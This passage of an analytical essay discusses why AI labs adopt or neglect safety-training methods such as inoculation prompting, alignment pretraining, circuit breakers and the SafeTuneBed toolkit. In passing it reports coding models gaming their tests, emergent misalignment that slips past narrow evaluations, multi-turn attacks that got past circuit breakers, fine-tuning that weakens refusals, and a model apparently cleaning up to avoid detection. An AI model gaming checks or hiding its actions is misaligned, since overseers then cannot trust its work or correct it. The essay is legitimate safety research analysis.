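| Circuit breakers | Adds a loss on the model's activations | Code and models | Gray Swan's own models, and a mention in xAI's draft framework | Gray Swan staff, but none from a frontier lab |
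| Inoculation prompting | Adds a sentence to the training prompts | Code | Anthropic, in reinforcement learning | Two from Anthropic on one of the two papers |
| Alignment pretraining | Adds synthetic documents to the data | Data, models and tests | None reported in the paper | None |

### Did insiders bring inoculation prompting to Anthropic?

The evidence that Anthropic used inoculation prompting comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Citing a 2025 report by Anthropic researchers, the paper states that the company used the method in production reinforcement learning, on tasks with automatically checkable answers. So Anthropic reported using the method within about three months of the October papers.

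Insiders probably explain much of this speed. Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the second paper, worked at Anthropic, and the research was part of the company's fellowship program. Anthropic also published a summary on its alignment blog. Its staff therefore knew about the method and trusted the evidence for it before outsiders could read about either.

The public code probably contributed little. Wichers and colleagues had tested only supervised fine-tuning on example answers and left reinforcement learning to future work, so Anthropic had to try the idea there on its own systems. Code that adds a sentence to each prompt would have been easy to write, but somebody had to argue that asking a model to cheat during training would make it behave better afterwards.

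However, the idea also came from outsiders. Tan and colleagues, none of whom worked at an AI company, gave the method its name. A third group was applying a similar technique in reinforcement learning at the time. Anthropic might have adopted the method from these papers alone, though perhaps later. We can't check this against other labs, because a lab could add the sentence to its prompts without telling anyone.

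The method also has a commercial benefit. A coding model that games its tests annoys paying customers, so a product team would want to fix that too. It is the only one of the four methods that addresses a problem customers notice, and the only one with documented use in a frontier lab's training.

Inoculation prompting also shows that a method can need very little code and still take a lot of work. The engineer has to know in advance which bad behavior the data will teach. In some of the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the method made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened its effect. The forum post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, whose author worked on one of the inoculation papers, describes tests of several prompts on a dataset of more realistic reward hacks. None of the prompts cleanly reduced the resulting misalignment.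 A lab that tried a single one-sentence prompt on its own data might see no benefit and give up.

### What a short trial can miss

The size of a trial depends on how often the thing it measures happens. Suppose a team compares two models by counting how often each one succeeds, or fails, on *n* samples. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, each model needs approximately

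n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| What the team wants to detect | Samples per model |
|---|---|
| A win rate that rises from 50 to 55 percent | About 1,600 |
| A failure rate that falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | About 470,000 |

The second trial needs about 300 times as many samples, even though halving a failure rate sounds like a much bigger improvement than adding five points to a win rate. With only 1,600 samples per model, the team would have a 79 percent chance of seeing no failures from either model, and it could then easily conclude that the method had nothing to fix.

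Generating 470,000 answers per model is feasible for a large lab, but checking them is harder. The team would expect about 47 failures from the old model and 24 from the new one. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one in a thousand safe answers, it would also flag about 470 safe answers from each model. People would have to review the flagged answers to find the real failures.

Rare failures matter because companies use models at large scale. A model that answers 10 million requests a day and fails on one in 10,000 of them will fail 1,000 times a day. Halving that rate would prevent 500 failures a day, but wouldn't noticeably change a score based on a few hundred questions.

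Safety researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing questions that provoke failures. A fall from 45 to 9 percent, as in the alignment pretraining experiment, would show up with roughly 20 questions per model, so a safety benefit can be as quick to measure as a gain in math. The team still has to decide whether the questions predict behavior in real use, and asking more questions of the same kind can't settle that.

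Dubiński and colleagues showed how misleading such questions can be. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also starts behaving badly on unrelated topics. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless conversations. They trained GPT-4o on such mixtures and tested it with eight standard questions, sampling 100 answers to each.

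With the remedy, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers on the standard test were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. But when the system prompt required answers to be placed inside Python code, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25 percent. It was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the training data was insecure code. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples could also pass the standard test but misbehave when the prompt involved code.

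Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. In the supervised experiments, a prompt that resembled the inoculation sentence could bring the bad behavior back, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but still present when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic is likely to have used the method. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using because they reduce misbehavior overall, as long as developers know that a model can do well on the standard questions and still misbehave elsewhere.

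A weak safety method can therefore pass its trial, and later trials may not reveal the mistake. When a lab scales up a method for mathematics, it keeps testing it on problems like those it cares about. But if it scales up a safety method and reuses the same eight safety questions, the method will pass again. Someone has to suspect the test is too narrow and write a harder one. Circuit breakers also illustrate the problem, because attackers later got past them by spreading a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

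### The safety cost

Even a lab that trusts a method's safety result has to weigh it against the capability the model would lose and the effort of implementing the method. Researchers often call these drawbacks a "safety tax". Tice and colleagues argue that labs are more likely to use safety methods when both drawbacks are small, and that inventors should therefore design methods to fit existing training pipelines.

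The researchers' own method takes little effort to adopt. It needs no new algorithm, model architecture or data filtering. A pretraining team can add synthetic documents to its existing data mixture, and the researchers released about 11 billion tokens of them, including the misaligned ones they used for comparison. A lab would need no new training code, whether it uses an open-source library or an in-house stack.

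The loss of capability is more debatable. Across seven benchmarks, the average score fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47, which Tice and colleagues describe as minimal. But some individual scores fell further. The model with added documents throughout training lost 11 points each on a set of easy science questions and a test of physical common sense. The two models given the documents late lost 6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though they did slightly better than the ordinary model at school math. The researchers could afford only one run per condition, so some of these differences may be noise.

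A team that chose methods by benchmark scores would probably reject this one. Labs compete over gains of a few points, and the trial would show a loss of 2 to 4 points. The large improvement in alignment would count only if somebody had decided beforehand to measure it and how much capability to give up for it.

The earlier model of when a trial is worth running needs one more term. Let *K* be the value to the lab of the capability that the method would cost it. The trial is then worth running when

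p × (V − K) > B + C

Suppose, as before, that the improvement is worth 200 days of an engineer's time, but the lost capability is worth 150. With library code, the trial takes 5 days and needs a 10 percent chance of success to be worth running, up from 2.5 percent. If the team has to build the method from the paper, the trial takes 34 days and needs a 68 percent chance. Library code therefore lowers the required chance by more percentage points than it did for a method with no lost capability. But if the lost capability is worth more than the improvement, the trial isn't worth running even if it took no time.

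For a method like DPO, a champion mainly has to persuade colleagues that it will work, because they already agree on the value of a better score. For a safety method, colleagues may accept that it works and still disagree about *V*, because the harm it reduces may never happen or may fall on people outside the company. Code and benchmarks can help show how well a method works, but the lab's leaders have to decide how much they value the benefit.

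A lab may also try a safety method, find it too expensive and keep quiet. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might prefer to keep an expensive technique out of public view, since critics could ask why it doesn't use it. The post doesn't document a case. It also quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. The lack of public reports about Safe RLHF and the other methods is therefore weak evidence that labs have never used them.

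### A common interface for safety methods

Safety methods are harder to try out because their inventors test them in different ways. Of the 24 methods that Hossain and colleagues counted, more than 60 percent had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. An engineer could not find the best one just by comparing the scores in the papers.

SafeTuneBed is a toolkit meant to fix this. It covers cases where a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then lets customers fine-tune it, and the customers' data weakens the refusals. This can happen by accident or because a customer adds harmful examples on purpose. The toolkit is built on PyTorch and Hugging Face software and has three kinds of interchangeable parts.

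- *Datasets* cover seven tasks, such as classifying news and solving school math problems, each with different amounts of harmful data mixed in.
- *Methods* share one interface. A contributor writes a function that takes a dataset and returns a trained model.
- *Tests* measure both safety and general ability, so the user sees what a method costs as well as what it achieves.

TRL provides something like the second part for post-training in general, but a lab trying a safety method also needs the other two. Shared tests are especially useful because most safety benchmarks don't run without repairs, as Chu and colleagues found.

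Hossain and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, attacks succeeded 13 percent of the time on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. When 30 percent of the data was harmful, the rate rose to over 62 percent. With a defense called Lisa, the corresponding rates were 17 and 49 percent. Lisa did slightly worse than no defense when the data was harmless and better when 30 percent of it was harmful, so testing only one of these conditions would have been misleading.

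These results are still limited. The toolkit counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no typical refusal phrase, so a harmless but confused answer counts as a successful attack. A frontier lab would also have to repeat the work on its own models and training code.

SafeTuneBed doesn't seem to have caught on. A search of preprints for its name finds only the paper that introduced it, although people may use it without mentioning it in a preprint. A common interface becomes useful when many inventors add their methods, but they have little reason to do so until many people use it. TRL got past this problem because a company paid its developers and because models such as Zephyr showed what it could do. SafeTuneBed, a university toolkit for one type of safety problem, has neither advantage.

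### Is a safety team all the audience a method needs?

Safety methods arguably have an easier route into labs than other methods. A new reinforcement learning loss has to compete for the attention of engineers who already have hundreds to choose from. A safety method may already have an audience, because large labs employ people to find ways to make models safer. They read the relevant papers, know many of the authors, and don't need convincing that the problem matters. If they lack only the time to build each method, working code could be enough.

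Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 supports part of this argument. The company tested the model's alignment during training and found, among other problems, that it could act harmfully when working on its own. Anthropic reports that these results showed its safety training had to improve. It has since changed its methods, data and rewards, and says its models' alignment has improved substantially since Claude Opus 4.5. The failure created demand for better methods inside the company, so an outside inventor with a relevant method would not have had to create that demand.

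*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a 2026 forum post, gives an example of a lab quickly adopting outside work. Researchers in MATS, a fellowship program, worked with Owain Evans on a technique for describing a model's internal activity in words, and published it in December 2025. Within months, Anthropic was using a tool based on it to examine Claude Mythos. In one case, the tool's output suggested that the model was cleaning up to avoid detection, although the model's written reasoning did not mention this. The post attributes the success of Evans's research to finding problems that labs could not ignore, and notes that many of the people involved collaborated with labs or joined them.

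This is good evidence that labs pay attention to outside safety research, but the tool examines a finished model and doesn't change how the lab trains it. A safety team can use such a tool on its own authority, without affecting the model's scores, and can stop at any time if it doesn't help. A training method has to go into an expensive run that other teams depend on. At OpenAI, for example, a separate team guides what goes into the final run. The safety team would have to persuade those colleagues to accept the risk and any loss of capability.

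The safety team would then be acting as the method's internal champion. An outside inventor may not need to find and convert a lone enthusiast, but a successful case would show only that code can help a champion, not that it can replace one. How much a safety team helps depends on the lab. French-Owen saw many people working on safety at OpenAI, but more of them worked on practical risks such as hate speech and prompt injection than on theoretical ones such as power-seeking. A method for theoretical risks would have a smaller audience there.

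Making methods easier to try would not have solved all of Anthropic's problems after Claude 4. By its own account, the company did not know at first what was causing the failures, or which remedies would work beyond the scenarios it had caught. A library could have supplied ten remedies to try that week, and several might have worked on those scenarios. But the team would still have had to work out why the model was misbehaving before it could tell which remedies would work more broadly.
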